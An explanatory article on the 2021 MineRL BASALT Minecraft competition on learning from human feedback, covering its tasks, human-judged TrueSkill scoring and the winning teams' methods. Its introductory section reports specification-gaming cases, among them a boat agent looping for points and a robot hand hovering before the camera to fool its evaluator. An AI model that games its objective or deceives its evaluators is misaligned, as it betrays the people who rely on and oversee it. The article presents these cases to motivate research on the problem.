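# The 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition and Its Organizers' Retrospective

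## What was the BASALT competition, and what was it meant to test?

In 2021, researchers led by Rohin Shah ran MineRL BASALT, a contest to build software agents for the video game Minecraft. BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. Entrants received four tasks described in ordinary English, such as building a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. People then watched videos of the agents and decided which had done better. The contest ran from July to December as part of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports who won, what went wrong and what the organizers would change.

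Five of the retrospective's sixteen authors organized the competition. The other eleven belonged to the three winning teams, because AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, had promised the top three teams an invitation to co-author the report. The winning teams therefore describe their own methods, and everyone who evaluates the contest either ran it or won it. This is normal for a competition report, but it is a reason to check the claims against the figures.

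Seven of the thirteen organizers came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy recommended a $70,000 grant for the competition under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and AI Journal also gave money.

### Why hand-written rewards fail

Many game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, code called a reward function scores its behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This depends on someone writing a reward function that captures what they want.

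OpenAI once trained such an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent instead circled in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

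Researchers call this specification gaming, where an agent satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) had collected around 60 cases in *Specification gaming*. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Better training methods can make this problem worse, because a strong algorithm can exploit loopholes that a weak one may never find.

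Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, argued that the problem arises because training treats the reward function as a complete and correct definition of good behaviour in every situation the agent might reach, including situations the function's designer never imagined. The organizers preferred to treat the function as evidence, possibly flawed or incomplete, of what the designer wants, and to add other kinds of evidence.

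That other evidence comes from people. The organizers call training on it "learning from human feedback", and by feedback they mean any information about the designer's intent, not only corrections. This includes demonstrations, which record what a person saw and did while performing the task, and comparisons, in which someone picks the better of two attempts. Learning from human feedback is therefore much broader than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique familiar from chatbots. Training an agent only to copy demonstrations also counts, so a team could serve the competition's stated aim without asking a person to judge an agent.

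According to the proposal, such methods might let AI systems do jobs that nobody can specify exactly, such as writing a good summary. They might help lawmakers, who cannot define "fair" or "safe" in code but could require developers to train a system to match what a reasonable person means by those words. They might also help with value alignment, the problem of getting powerful systems to pursue people's goals rather than a faulty stand-in for them. Specification gaming can still occur with these methods, though. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned, from human feedback, to hover between the camera and an object so that the evaluator believed it had grasped the object.

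### The trouble with the existing tests

According to his biography in the proposal, Shah created the competition out of frustration "at the lack of good benchmarks for preference learning algorithms". Researchers typically took a reinforcement learning benchmark, trained an agent on feedback instead of the reward, and then scored the agent with the benchmark's reward function. Common choices were Atari games and MuJoCo, a physics simulator with simple robots. In both, an agent can score well while learning almost nothing from people.

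In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly dies or gets stuck, so whatever keeps the game going also tends to raise the score. Burda, Edwards and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), trained agents on 48 Atari games with no reward from the game, only a bonus for reaching situations the agents could not yet predict. These agents could still learn to collect points.

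The MuJoCo case is easier to state exactly. Hopper is a one-legged robot that should hop forward, and an attempt ends early if it falls. In a family of methods called adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the discriminator, looks at each step the agent takes and estimates the probability D that the step came from an expert. A common formula turns that estimate into a reward:

r = −log(1 − D)

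This number is never negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that it therefore rewards the agent for staying alive, whatever the discriminator has learned. If D is fixed at one half, the discriminator cannot tell expert from agent, yet the agent still receives log 2, about 0.69, at every step. The competition proposal cites a result in which an agent trained on that constant reward in Hopper scored about 1,000 points, roughly a third of an expert's score. In his Alignment Newsletter, Shah described the agent as standing still.

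The same formula hurts performance when the task is to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues analyzed a tiny world with a start, a midpoint and a goal, where the expert walks straight to the goal. With a standard discount of 0.99 per step, an agent that steps back from the midpoint once and repeats its first move earns more reward than one that copies the expert, unless the reward for the first move is below about 2 percent of the reward for the last. With a fully trained discriminator, the first reward is about 63 percent of the last, so the agent does best by looping, like the boat. How good an imitation method looks can therefore depend on whether the benchmark happens to reward survival.

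Shah also worried that any researcher who can see the true score will use it to tune their settings, and that the method will then look better than it would on a task where no such score exists.

Using Minecraft addressed part of this complaint. In Pong, an agent either hits the ball back or loses, so there is hardly any other goal to confuse with the right one. Minecraft players explore, farm, build and fight, and very little in the game indicates which of these a designer wants an agent to do. The organizers also wanted tasks that no program could grade, since such a program can serve as a reward function, so they relied on human judges. Shah conceded in reply to a reader that the organizers could have graded agents with game data withheld from entrants. They considered this but found no tasks of that kind that they liked as much.

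### The four tasks

An agent receives a player's view of the game as an image of only 64 by 64 pixels. It acts through the usual controls for walking, jumping, turning the camera, and equipping and using items, and it ends an attempt by throwing a snowball. MineRL's *General Information*, the software documentation, lists what each agent carries at the start.

| Task | Starting place | Items, besides a snowball | Goal |
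|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Plains | None | Find a natural cave and throw the snowball inside it |
| MakeWaterfall | Steep hills | Water, stone pickaxe, stone shovel, 20 cobblestone blocks | Make a beautiful waterfall, move to a good viewpoint and "photograph" it with the snowball |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | A village on the plains | 64 fences, 64 gates, and carrot, wheat and seeds as bait | Pen two animals of one kind beside a house, without harming the village |
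| BuildVillageHouse | A village in a random landscape | Stone pickaxe, stone axe, 26 kinds of building material and ornament | Build a house in the village's style, without harming the village, then show it off |

Of the competition's tasks, FindCave has the most objective criterion for success, and a program with access to the game's map might well be able to check it. Entrants had no such access, and code that works from pixels must distinguish a cave from a shadow, a pit or an overhang.

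With MakeWaterfall, part of the difficulty is taste. The judges consider whether the agent made a waterfall and also how the picture looks. History matters too, because an agent that photographs a natural waterfall has failed even if the picture is lovely. (The documentation lists one bucket of water, whereas AIcrowd's *MakeWaterfall* page and the proposal give two. One is enough for a large waterfall.)

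It is easy to write code that counts the animals inside a fence, but hard to write code that checks whether the agent has harmed the village. AIcrowd's *CreateVillageAnimalPen* page lists taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers as examples of harm. It also notes that the agent may need to reshape the ground around a house to fit the pen, so a rule against altering the village's surroundings would forbid legitimate work. A list of banned acts would miss any harm its author didn't think of.

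BuildVillageHouse has the same clause and also requires the house to match the village's style. Villages in the plains, savannah, taiga and desert use different materials, so the agent must recognise the style and pick matching materials from its stock. According to AIcrowd's *BuildVillageHouse* page, the agent should also build in an appropriate location, for example beside the village path, and then give a brief tour, turning slowly to show the walls and roof. The organizers meant this to be the hardest task and FindCave the easiest.

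### What entrants received, and the rules

The organizers supplied 40 to 80 human demonstrations for each task. Each demonstration recorded the player's view and actions 20 times a second, and some ran longer than the agents' time limit.

They also supplied a working baseline agent, which they had trained by behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict the action the demonstrator took in each situation. Training took a couple of hours on a single graphics processor. Copying alone fell short on MakeWaterfall, where the baseline learned to walk up to waterfalls but typically did not make one. Demonstrators spent most of their time crossing the hills and only an instant placing water, so the crucial action hardly appears in the data. The baseline also had no memory, and AIcrowd noted that such an agent can hardly tell whether it made the waterfall in front of it or the waterfall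 was already there.

Prizes for submissions totaled $11,000, including $5,000 for first place. Entrants who lacked computing resources could apply for a $500 grant, and 26 of the 27 applicants got one.

Teams could use almost any method, including scripting behaviour by hand or writing a reward function, even though the contest was about doing without one. In the discussion under the launch post, *BASALT*, Shah explained that designers in the real world know their task in advance and use whatever works, so a realistic test should let them. He still expected hand-written rules to fall short, and the organizers had dropped a couple of candidate tasks that such rules seemed able to solve.

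The main rule barred teams from using hidden data from the Minecraft simulator, such as the distance to the nearest tree or the blocks on all sides of the agent. Such data would not be directly available in the physical world. The ban applied to training as well as play, so a team could not have the game engine generate pictures of trees and train a tree detector on them. Teams also could not use pretrained models that had not been public before the competition started.

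Teams could use at most four days of computing and ten hours of online human feedback (judgements or corrections that people give while the agent is learning) to train for all four tasks together. The proposal had suggested a looser limit of five hours of feedback per task. The caps kept the contest from going to whoever could afford the largest network and the most labour, and were meant to favour methods that use people's time well. They also made it affordable for the organizers to retrain the leading entries as a check against cheating. Contractors would supply the feedback during retraining, so a team that wanted feedback had to build an English-language interface and explain it in no more than ten pages.

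### How BASALT differed from MineRL Diamond

BASALT had a sister competition, MineRL Diamond, which shared its software, its online community and some of its organizers. Agents in MineRL Diamond had to obtain a diamond, which takes a long sequence of gathering and crafting, and a fixed reward function scored their progress. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) lists the rewards, which rise from 1 point for a log and 2 for planks to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond. An agent could earn each reward only once per attempt.

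Diamond entrants also had human demonstrations, but the code already defined the goal, and the demonstrations helped agents reach it with less trial and error. This mattered in Diamond's research track, which limited training to eight million interactions with the game and prohibited hand-written behaviour. A second track, for newcomers, lifted both restrictions. In BASALT, demonstrations and other feedback had to replace the reward function, since nothing else in the training environment marked success.

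The known rewards still had a use for BASALT entrants. A team building a method that learns from comparisons could rehearse it on one of Diamond's environments, such as tree-chopping, with a formula in place of the human judge. The proposal suggested one in which the simulated judge prefers attempt τ₁ to attempt τ₂ with probability

P(τ₁ > τ₂) = exp(βR(τ₁)) / [exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂))]

where R is the total reward an attempt earned and β sets how reliable the judge is. At β = 0 the judge picks at random. As β grows, the judge almost always picks the attempt with the higher reward.

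## How were the agents judged, and how far can the ranking be trusted?

BASALT had no reward function, so the organizers asked people to judge videos of the agents and converted those judgements into scores. The method they used to calculate the scores affected who won first prize.

### From videos to scores

The organizers recorded videos of each submitted agent in test worlds that the teams had not seen. Minecraft generates each world from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same landscape. In each match, a judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same test world and chose the agent that had done better. Because they shared a world, neither agent could win just by starting closer to a cave.

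The agents' low-resolution view was too coarse for people to watch comfortably. According to AIcrowd, the evaluation software therefore ran the game at normal resolution for the video and shrank each frame before passing it to the agent. The shrunken frames differ slightly from those the game renders at low resolution, and differences too small for a person to notice can make a neural network perform worse. The organizers guessed that this would not matter much. Teams could avoid the mismatch by training on shrunken frames, but training might then take two to three times as long.

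In the proposal, Shah and colleagues planned for judges to first read the task description and study example videos of known quality, so that they would apply similar standards. Judges would also answer questions about specific features of each performance, which could help a team understand a low score. For the final ranking, the organizers used paid contractors and barred entrants from judging to reduce sabotage and noise. The retrospective thanks eight people by name for making these comparisons.

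The organizers ranked the agents using TrueSkill, a rating system also used for players of online games. Unlike a tally of wins, it accounts for some agents facing stronger opponents than others. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022), by the winning team, KAIROS, explains how it works. TrueSkill represents each agent's skill as a bell curve centred on the best estimate, with a width that represents the uncertainty. After each win, loss or draw, it updates both agents' curves using Bayes' theorem. Beating a highly rated agent raises an estimate more than beating a low-rated one, and a draw pulls the two estimates together.

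An agent that is good at one task may be bad at another, so the organizers rated agents separately on each of the four tasks. They collected thousands of comparisons, until the ranking was reasonably stable. At that point, the uncertainty on a single rating was typically around 0.7.

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, a later paper on the competition's data, defended the choice of TrueSkill. Elo, the chess rating system, moves points from the loser to the winner but attaches no uncertainty to a rating. Having judges mark each agent separately raises other problems, such as what mark to give an agent that completes half a task, and how to keep marks consistent from one agent to the next. (They also credit TrueSkill with handling matches among more than two agents, but BASALT's judges only ever compared two.)

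To combine the four tasks, the organizers converted each rating x into

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here μ is the average rating on that task, and σ is the standard deviation of the agents' ratings, not TrueSkill's uncertainty about any one agent. Subtracting μ puts the average agent at zero. Dividing by σ stops a task with widely spread ratings from dominating the total. The "max" keeps the divisor from falling below 1. A team's final score was the average of its four results.

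The organizers then checked the leading teams for cheating. A team might have trained its agent on hidden simulator data, or with more computing than the rules allowed, and then submitted training code that had not produced that agent. The organizers read the code and ran the training again, within the contest's limits on computing and human feedback. Under AIcrowd's plan, they would also remove files larger than 30 megabytes, which might hold a pretrained model or a large dataset. They could disqualify a team if retraining produced a significantly worse agent. The retrained agents behaved much like the submitted ones, and the organizers disqualified nobody. The ranking is based on the agents that the teams submitted.

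### The final leaderboard

Ten teams appear on the final leaderboard, along with the organizers' behavioural cloning baseline. These are the top four and the baseline, which came eighth of the eleven:

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| MakeWaterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
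| BuildVillageHouse | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

KAIROS's average is (−0.23 + 2.81 + 0.15 − 0.06) / 4 = 0.67, and all of it comes from MakeWaterfall, since KAIROS was slightly below average across the other three tasks. It came seventh on FindCave, only 0.03 ahead of the baseline. Obsidian came first or second on every task and would have won without MakeWaterfall, while KAIROS would have come fourth.

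KAIROS's normalised score on the waterfall task was close to the maximum possible. When one agent is far ahead of the rest, its rating also raises σ, which lowers its normalised score. With eleven entries, no agent can score above about 3.02 under this formula.

The organizers wanted the total score to reflect the size of the differences between agents, and by that standard a team that does one task far better than everyone else deserves a lot of credit. But they had also hoped that counting all four tasks would encourage general-purpose methods over task-specific coding. Averaging scores this way can reward a specialist, as it did in 2021.

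### What the floor changed

Under the July 2021 proposal, the organizers would have divided each task's ratings by their standard deviation, however small it was.

Dividing each task's published scores by their standard deviation gives an estimate of what would have happened under the proposal's rule. The organizers did not make these calculations, which use scores rounded to two decimal places. Across the eleven entries, the standard deviations are about 0.55 on FindCave, 1.00 on MakeWaterfall, 0.75 on CreateVillageAnimalPen and 0.09 on BuildVillageHouse, so the floor took effect on every task except MakeWaterfall.

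| Team | Published average | Without MakeWaterfall | No floor | No floor, without BuildVillageHouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 0.74 | 1.28 | 1.16 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| mina | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.21 |

Under the original rule, obsidian would have won easily. KAIROS would have dropped from first to fourth, and mina would have taken the third prize.

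The organizers had a good reason for the floor. If all the agents perform about equally on a task, σ is tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial differences into large ones. On BuildVillageHouse, one such task, mina scored 0.18 above average, well within the uncertainty of 0.7. That difference adds about 0.05 to mina's final average with the floor, but would have added about 0.49 without it, nearly as much as the published gap between third and fourth place.

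This explains mina's rise in the "No floor" column, but not why KAIROS loses first place. Leaving out BuildVillageHouse and rescaling the other three tasks still puts KAIROS behind obsidian and NotYourRL. Those two teams did well on FindCave and CreateVillageAnimalPen, where the floor also reduced the value of a lead. The organizers' argument also has some force on FindCave, where the spread of 0.55 was smaller than the typical uncertainty, but it is weaker on CreateVillageAnimalPen.

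The timing of the change matters because a floor set after the scores came in would be open to question, even if the motive was sound. In the retrospective, Shah and colleagues explain why they added the floor, but not when. During the contest, AIcrowd's page described the overall score as an aggregate of z-scores, the usual name for the version without a floor, and linked to a separate document for the details. The organizers kept the floor in 2022, according to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), the retrospective on that year's contest.

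### How much of the order is noise?

The organizers wrote that a second evaluation might plausibly reorder the top three teams, but that there was "a large difference" between those teams and all the others. The published uncertainty allows a rough test of both claims. This calculation, again not the organizers' own, assumes that every score has an error of 0.7 and that the four tasks are independent.

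Error on a team's average: √(4 × 0.7²) / 4 = 0.35

Error on the difference between two teams: √2 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5

The gap between KAIROS in first and NotYourRL in third is 0.12, about a quarter of that error. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is roughly a 40 percent chance that NotYourRL's true average was higher than KAIROS's, so the organizers were right to be cautious about the order of the top three.

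Their other statement looks too strong. The gap between NotYourRL in third and mina in fourth is 0.50, about one standard error, which leaves roughly a one-in-six chance that mina was better. It's still more likely than not that the right three teams won the main prizes.

The figure of 0.7 may be too high for some tasks. If every BuildVillageHouse score had an independent error of 0.7, the scores would scatter by about that much even among identical agents, but they scattered by only 0.09. When judges call most matches a draw, TrueSkill can produce estimates that are close together but still individually uncertain. Using 0.09 as the error for that task reduces the error on a difference between teams from 0.5 to about 0.43. This makes the gap between third and fourth a little more convincing, but the order of the top three is still unclear.

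Judges apparently called most matches a draw. In the 2022 retrospective, Milani and colleagues put the 2021 draw rate at 80 percent, compared with 27 to 44 percent in 2022, depending on the task. They cite the 2021 retrospective for the figure, but the preprint of that paper does not contain it. The number is still credible because several people organized both contests and would have known the data, though a breakdown by task would be better. A draw suggests that two agents are about equally good or equally bad, but it does little to show which is better. Milani and colleagues caution that the fall in 2022 might reflect a change of judges, from a small group of contractors to a larger pool of online workers.

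KAIROS's waterfall result is the safest on the leaderboard, because it led obsidian by 2.60 and the error on a difference between two agents on a single task is about 1.0. In a later experiment by the KAIROS team, Goecks and colleagues collected 268 comparisons from seven people and found their agent far ahead of a behavioural cloning agent on MakeWaterfall, with ratings of 26.5 and 15.2. On FindCave the two were nearly level, at 25.1 and 24.3. The winners ran this test on their own agent, so it isn't independent evidence, but it does reproduce the uneven profile on the official leaderboard, including the part that is unflattering to them. The uncertainties in their experiment ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 per task, which helps explain why the organizers needed thousands of comparisons.

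TrueSkill's uncertainty estimate also doesn't account for errors the judges share. If the contractors all cared too much about smooth movement, for example, more comparisons from them would reduce the uncertainty without correcting the ranking. In their proposal, the organizers considered this kind of bias and did not think it a major problem for a competition, because entrants should aim to please the judges rather than the organizers. They accepted that in real applications someone would have to check that the judges' opinions reflect what matters.

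Even a perfectly reliable ranking would only compare the agents with one another. A score of 1.07 on FindCave does not measure how often obsidian's agent found a cave. The organizers reported that the best agents succeeded far less often than people do, but the leaderboard includes no human players, so it does not show the size of that gap.

For the same reason, scores are not comparable across years. The baseline averaged −0.21 in 2021 and −0.32 in 2022, although the 2022 version started from VPT, an OpenAI model that had already learned to move around Minecraft from gameplay video. The 2022 baseline was competing against a different group, so its lower score does not mean that it was worse.

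### The public leaderboard, the cost and the delay

In their proposal, the organizers estimated that paid judging would cost about $100 per submission, too much to repeat throughout the contest. They therefore planned to pay contractors only at the end and to use unpaid judges for a public leaderboard until then. Anyone could compare two videos on the site. The organizers also proposed requiring teams to judge other agents with every submission after their first, which they estimated would take one or two hours for a full set of four agents. AIcrowd also ran a lottery with five $100 prizes, in which every comparison counted as an entry.

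Two of the five lottery winners belonged to teams that finished in the top three, so some of the volunteers had a stake in the results. This was one reason to use outside contractors for the final ranking. But the bigger problem was that the public leaderboard never had enough comparisons for a reliable ranking, as the organizers concluded. The final leaderboard had "a completely different ranking".

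This was a serious failure because the contest had no reward function. MineRL Diamond teams could run their agents and get a score, while BASALT teams could watch their own videos but relied for an outside opinion on a leaderboard that predicted the final result poorly. The organizers also planned to use the public ranking to choose 50 entries for paid judging, so in a larger contest its errors could have eliminated a strong agent before any contractor saw it. In 2022 the organizers themselves graded one recording of each submission from 1 to 5 for the provisional ranking, according to AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*.

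The estimate of $100 may also have been low. The 2021 retrospective doesn't give the final cost of judging, but Milani and colleagues report that judging the 2022 contest cost $14,849 and produced 3,049 usable comparisons, or nearly $5 each. Those comparisons covered 17 players, including two humans and an agent that acted at random, so the average cost was about $870 per player. The 2022 judges answered more detailed questions and had to justify each choice in writing, so judging may well have been cheaper in 2021. Still, testing one new agent properly would probably cost a research group hundreds of dollars.

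Evaluation also took longer than planned. Submissions closed on 15 October, and the proposal allowed two weeks for scoring and two more for validation, with the winners to be announced on 12 November. The organizers finished only about a week before the competition's NeurIPS session on 9 December, and AIcrowd (2021) congratulated the winners in a forum post the day before the session. The delay occurred even though the organizers had less work than expected. There were fewer submissions, and none of the top teams used online human feedback, so no contractor was needed during retraining. The organizers blamed too short a timetable, and they had also run into technical problems with their new evaluation system.

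The organizers nevertheless saw advantages in human judging. Judges can describe how an agent fails as well as whether it fails. The organizers could also keep the rules loose, because any method that solved the task counted as progress, and they received almost no requests to clarify them. Past Diamond contests had strictly limited methods to keep teams from winning in ways that defeated the purpose. According to the 2022 retrospective, such limits require organizers to check compliance and keep explaining which methods are allowed. BASALT avoided most of that work, but its results were slower and less certain.

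## What did the winning teams build, and did they learn from human feedback?

All three winning teams trained on the organizers' demonstrations. KAIROS put learned components inside a hand-written plan for each task. Obsidian trained one imitation method on all four tasks. NotYourRL tried to learn a reward from preferences but submitted an agent trained by imitation alone. Nobody judged or corrected any of the three agents during training.

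### KAIROS: a hand-written plan with learned parts

KAIROS had four members, from the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities. They first tried to train agents to do whole tasks from the data. According to Goecks and colleagues, behavioural cloning produced weak agents because it needs many good demonstrations, and adversarial imitation was impractical with the computing available. The team therefore divided each task into steps and used learning only for the steps where it had enough data.

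The agent had to recognise its surroundings from a 64-by-64-pixel image, so the team trained an image classifier. People labelled 81,888 frames from the demonstrations, choosing from 13 labels such as "inside cave", "has animals" and "has open space". A frame could have several labels, and slightly more than half had only "none". Some of the most useful situations were rare. The label for animals inside a pen made up 0.81 percent of the total.

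A network trained on that mix could do well by answering "none" most of the time. To prevent this, the team sampled each class with a weight of

1 − N/M

where N is the number of labels in the class and M is the total number. Across the 13 classes these weights add up to about 12, so dividing by 12 turns them into probabilities. The share of "none" then falls from 54 percent of the labels to about 4 percent of the training samples, while animals inside a pen rise to about 8 percent.

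The rules also hid the agent's coordinates, so KAIROS estimated its position from its own actions. A Minecraft player walks at 4.317 metres per second and the game runs at 20 frames per second, so each frame of walking adds about 0.216 metres. Adding up the camera turns gives the heading θ, and with speed V the position changes at the rates

dx/dt = V cos θ and dy/dt = V sin θ

The software marked on the resulting map what the classifier recognised, which let the agent return to animals it had passed earlier. But the estimate assumed flat ground and a clear path. The team could not reliably detect when the agent was stuck, so five seconds of walking into a wall would put the map off by more than 21 metres.

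The agent moved around using a second network, which the team trained separately for each task by behavioural cloning. The team removed every action except movement from the training data. Walking takes up most of the demonstrations, so the team had more data for it than for any other behaviour.

A state machine tied these parts together. This is a program that keeps track of the current step and moves to the next one when some condition holds. On MakeWaterfall it worked like this:

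1. The navigation network steers the agent into the mountains.
2. When the classifier detects that the agent is at the top of a mountain, a script places extra blocks to make the waterfall higher.
3. The script points the camera down, equips the water bucket and empties it.
4. The agent walks forward, away from the waterfall.
5. It turns around and throws the snowball, which takes the "photograph" and ends the attempt.

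The networks only get the agent to the right place and detect that it has arrived. A script then pours the water, and the state machine tracks whether the water has been poured, which avoids both of the baseline's problems on this task. Another script gets the agent out of the water whenever the classifier detects swimming.

Building was harder. For the animal pen, KAIROS's agent looked for an open area of about six by six blocks and then replayed the actions a human demonstrator had taken while building a pen. A replay can't adapt to uneven ground or a misplaced block. The agent then used the map to find the nearest animals, held out food and tried to lead them back. KAIROS also built houses by replaying a demonstrator's actions, and its plan for that task had no step for identifying the village's style, although the task required the house to match it.

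### How much did learning add?

KAIROS compared its agent, which it called the hybrid, with three alternatives. The first was a behavioural cloning agent. The second, the "engineered" agent, was the same as the hybrid except that it explored with random movements and camera turns instead of the navigation network. The third was human players, recorded in the competition's demonstrations. The team had ten videos of each of the four for each task. Seven people made the 268 comparisons, choosing each time which player had done the task best, which was fastest and which looked more human. They could also answer "none".

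These are the ratings for doing the task best:

| Task | Behavioural cloning | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 24.32 | 24.29 | 25.14 | 32.90 |
| MakeWaterfall | 15.16 | 23.16 | 26.53 | 24.39 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 21.87 | 23.56 | 26.49 | 33.89 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 19.83 | 25.81 | 23.81 | 39.05 |
| All tasks | 20.30 | 24.21 | 25.49 | 32.56 |

The hybrid agent's overall rating is 5.19 points higher than behavioural cloning's. The engineered agent, which did not learn to navigate, is 3.91 points higher. Learned navigation accounts for the remaining 1.28 points, which is less than the uncertainty the team gives for either agent's overall rating (1.40 for the hybrid and 1.46 for the engineered agent).

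Those uncertainties are averages of the figures for the four tasks, which makes the overall ratings look less precise than they are. If the errors on different tasks are independent, they partly cancel out, and the error on the gap between the two agents is about 1.0. A lead of 1.28 is still weak evidence, because there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that the engineered agent was at least as good. The engineered agent was rated higher on BuildVillageHouse, though that gap could also be due to chance.

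The engineered agent still depended on learning. Goecks and colleagues describe it as purely hand-designed, but it kept the classifier and therefore relied on the labelled frames. The classifier determined when the scripts poured water or threw the snowball in a cave. The team did not test a version without it, so the experiment can't separate the value of the scripts from that of the classifier.

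Human players were about seven points ahead of the hybrid overall. If the team used TrueSkill's default settings, a lead of that size means winning nearly nine in ten matches, ignoring draws. The exception was MakeWaterfall, where judges preferred the hybrid to the human player in 70 percent of matches. However, the 268 comparisons were spread over four tasks and six pairings, so each pairing had only about 11 matches per task on average. The human players also weren't always able or willing to do the task as described. They took longer to choose a spot, and some recordings did not show a completed task. The result reflects those recordings more than how well a person could do when trying to win.

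KAIROS also won the competition's $500 prize for the most human-like agent, for which judges compared agents on that quality alone. In the team's own test, the behavioural cloning agent scored lowest for human-likeness, at 20.09, even though it had learned only by copying people. Goecks and colleagues think this was because it had no script for escaping water and other obstacles. The engineered agent, which wandered at random, scored 26.02, close to the hybrid's 26.94. Judges may well have been responding to whether an agent got stuck, so the prize is not good evidence that KAIROS had learned to act like a person.

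### Obsidian: one imitation method for every task

Obsidian, a team of Divyansh Garg and Edmund Mills, used a much less task-specific method, Inverse Q-Learning (IQ-Learn), which Garg and four colleagues had published that year. Garg's part in that work is a reason for caution about the retrospective's description of IQ-Learn as a large improvement on earlier methods.

IQ-Learn is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from someone's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Unlike adversarial methods, IQ-Learn needs no discriminator. It trains a single function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. The agent's choices follow directly from it:

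π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a, and the sum covers every available action a′. The reward comes from the same function:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

V measures how good a situation is, s′ is the situation that follows the action, E is the average over the situations that might follow, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The immediate reward is the part of an action's value that doesn't come from the next situation.

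Suppose an agent on a ledge can pour water, with a Q-value of 2, or walk on, with a Q-value of 1. It pours the water with a probability of about 73 percent. If the next situation has a value of 1.5 and γ is 0.99, the reward for pouring is 2 − 0.99 × 1.5, or about 0.5. Training raises the rewards for the demonstrators' actions while holding down the values of situations in general, because otherwise Q could grow everywhere.

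Unlike behavioural cloning, IQ-Learn takes into account where an action leads, so an agent can learn to avoid situations from which it can't get back to what the demonstrators did. Obsidian used the online version, in which the agent also plays the game and learns from its own experience, without human feedback. IQ-Learn has no independent measure of success, so it treats a demonstrator's actions as good behaviour even if the demonstrator failed at the task.

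The obsidian team gave its agent memory by adding an LSTM, a network that carries information from one moment to the next. Shah and colleagues report that this helped the agent swim, which requires repeating the same action for a long time. On MakeWaterfall, the agent learned to stay near the waterfall and end the attempt after placing the water, while similar agents without memory moved away. Training on longer sequences helped most on this task. AIcrowd had suggested adding memory in its advice to entrants, for much the same reason. The retrospective gives no scores for the agent with and without the LSTM, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

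Between tasks, Obsidian changed the available actions, how the network received the inventory, a few training settings and the length of training. It also removed moments when demonstrators did nothing, shifted images sideways at random to add variety, and let the agent end an attempt only when it was confident enough. These adjustments are small compared with KAIROS's scripts, so Obsidian's strong results across several tasks are better evidence for a general method than KAIROS's narrow first place.

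### NotYourRL: a reward model without human judges

NotYourRL, a team of five, came closest to the learning from comparisons that people now associate with RLHF. It largely followed a method that Borja Ibarz and colleagues developed for Atari games in 2018. The team first trained a Q-network to imitate the demonstrations, with a penalty when it failed to rate the demonstrator's action highest. The agent then played the game, and the software paired short clips of its behaviour and labelled one of each pair as better. A reward model learned from those labels, the Q-network trained on the predicted rewards, and the cycle repeated.

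The reward model gives each clip a number. The usual way to turn two such numbers into a preference is to use the formula given earlier for a simulated judge, setting β to 1 and replacing the known rewards with predicted ones.

If clip A has a predicted reward of 2 and clip B a predicted reward of 0, the predicted chance that A is better is exp(2) / [exp(2) + exp(0)], or about 88 percent. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, which is about 0.13 if the label favours A and 2.13 if it favours B. In the second case, training lowers A's reward and raises B's.

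Normally a person would provide the labels. NotYourRL ran short of time and generated them automatically with three rules:

- A clip of a human demonstrator beats a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent beats a clip of random actions.
- A clip from later in an attempt beats one from earlier.

The reward model predicted the preferred clip with more than 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks. But training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left out that stage and submitted the Q-network trained by imitation.

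Those results are compatible because the accuracy measures agreement with the three rules, and none of the rules involves a cave, a waterfall, a pen or a house. A model could learn to tell people from agents by how smoothly the camera moves, and then score a person walking across an empty field higher than an agent standing in a cave. The second rule mostly teaches the model to recognise random movement.

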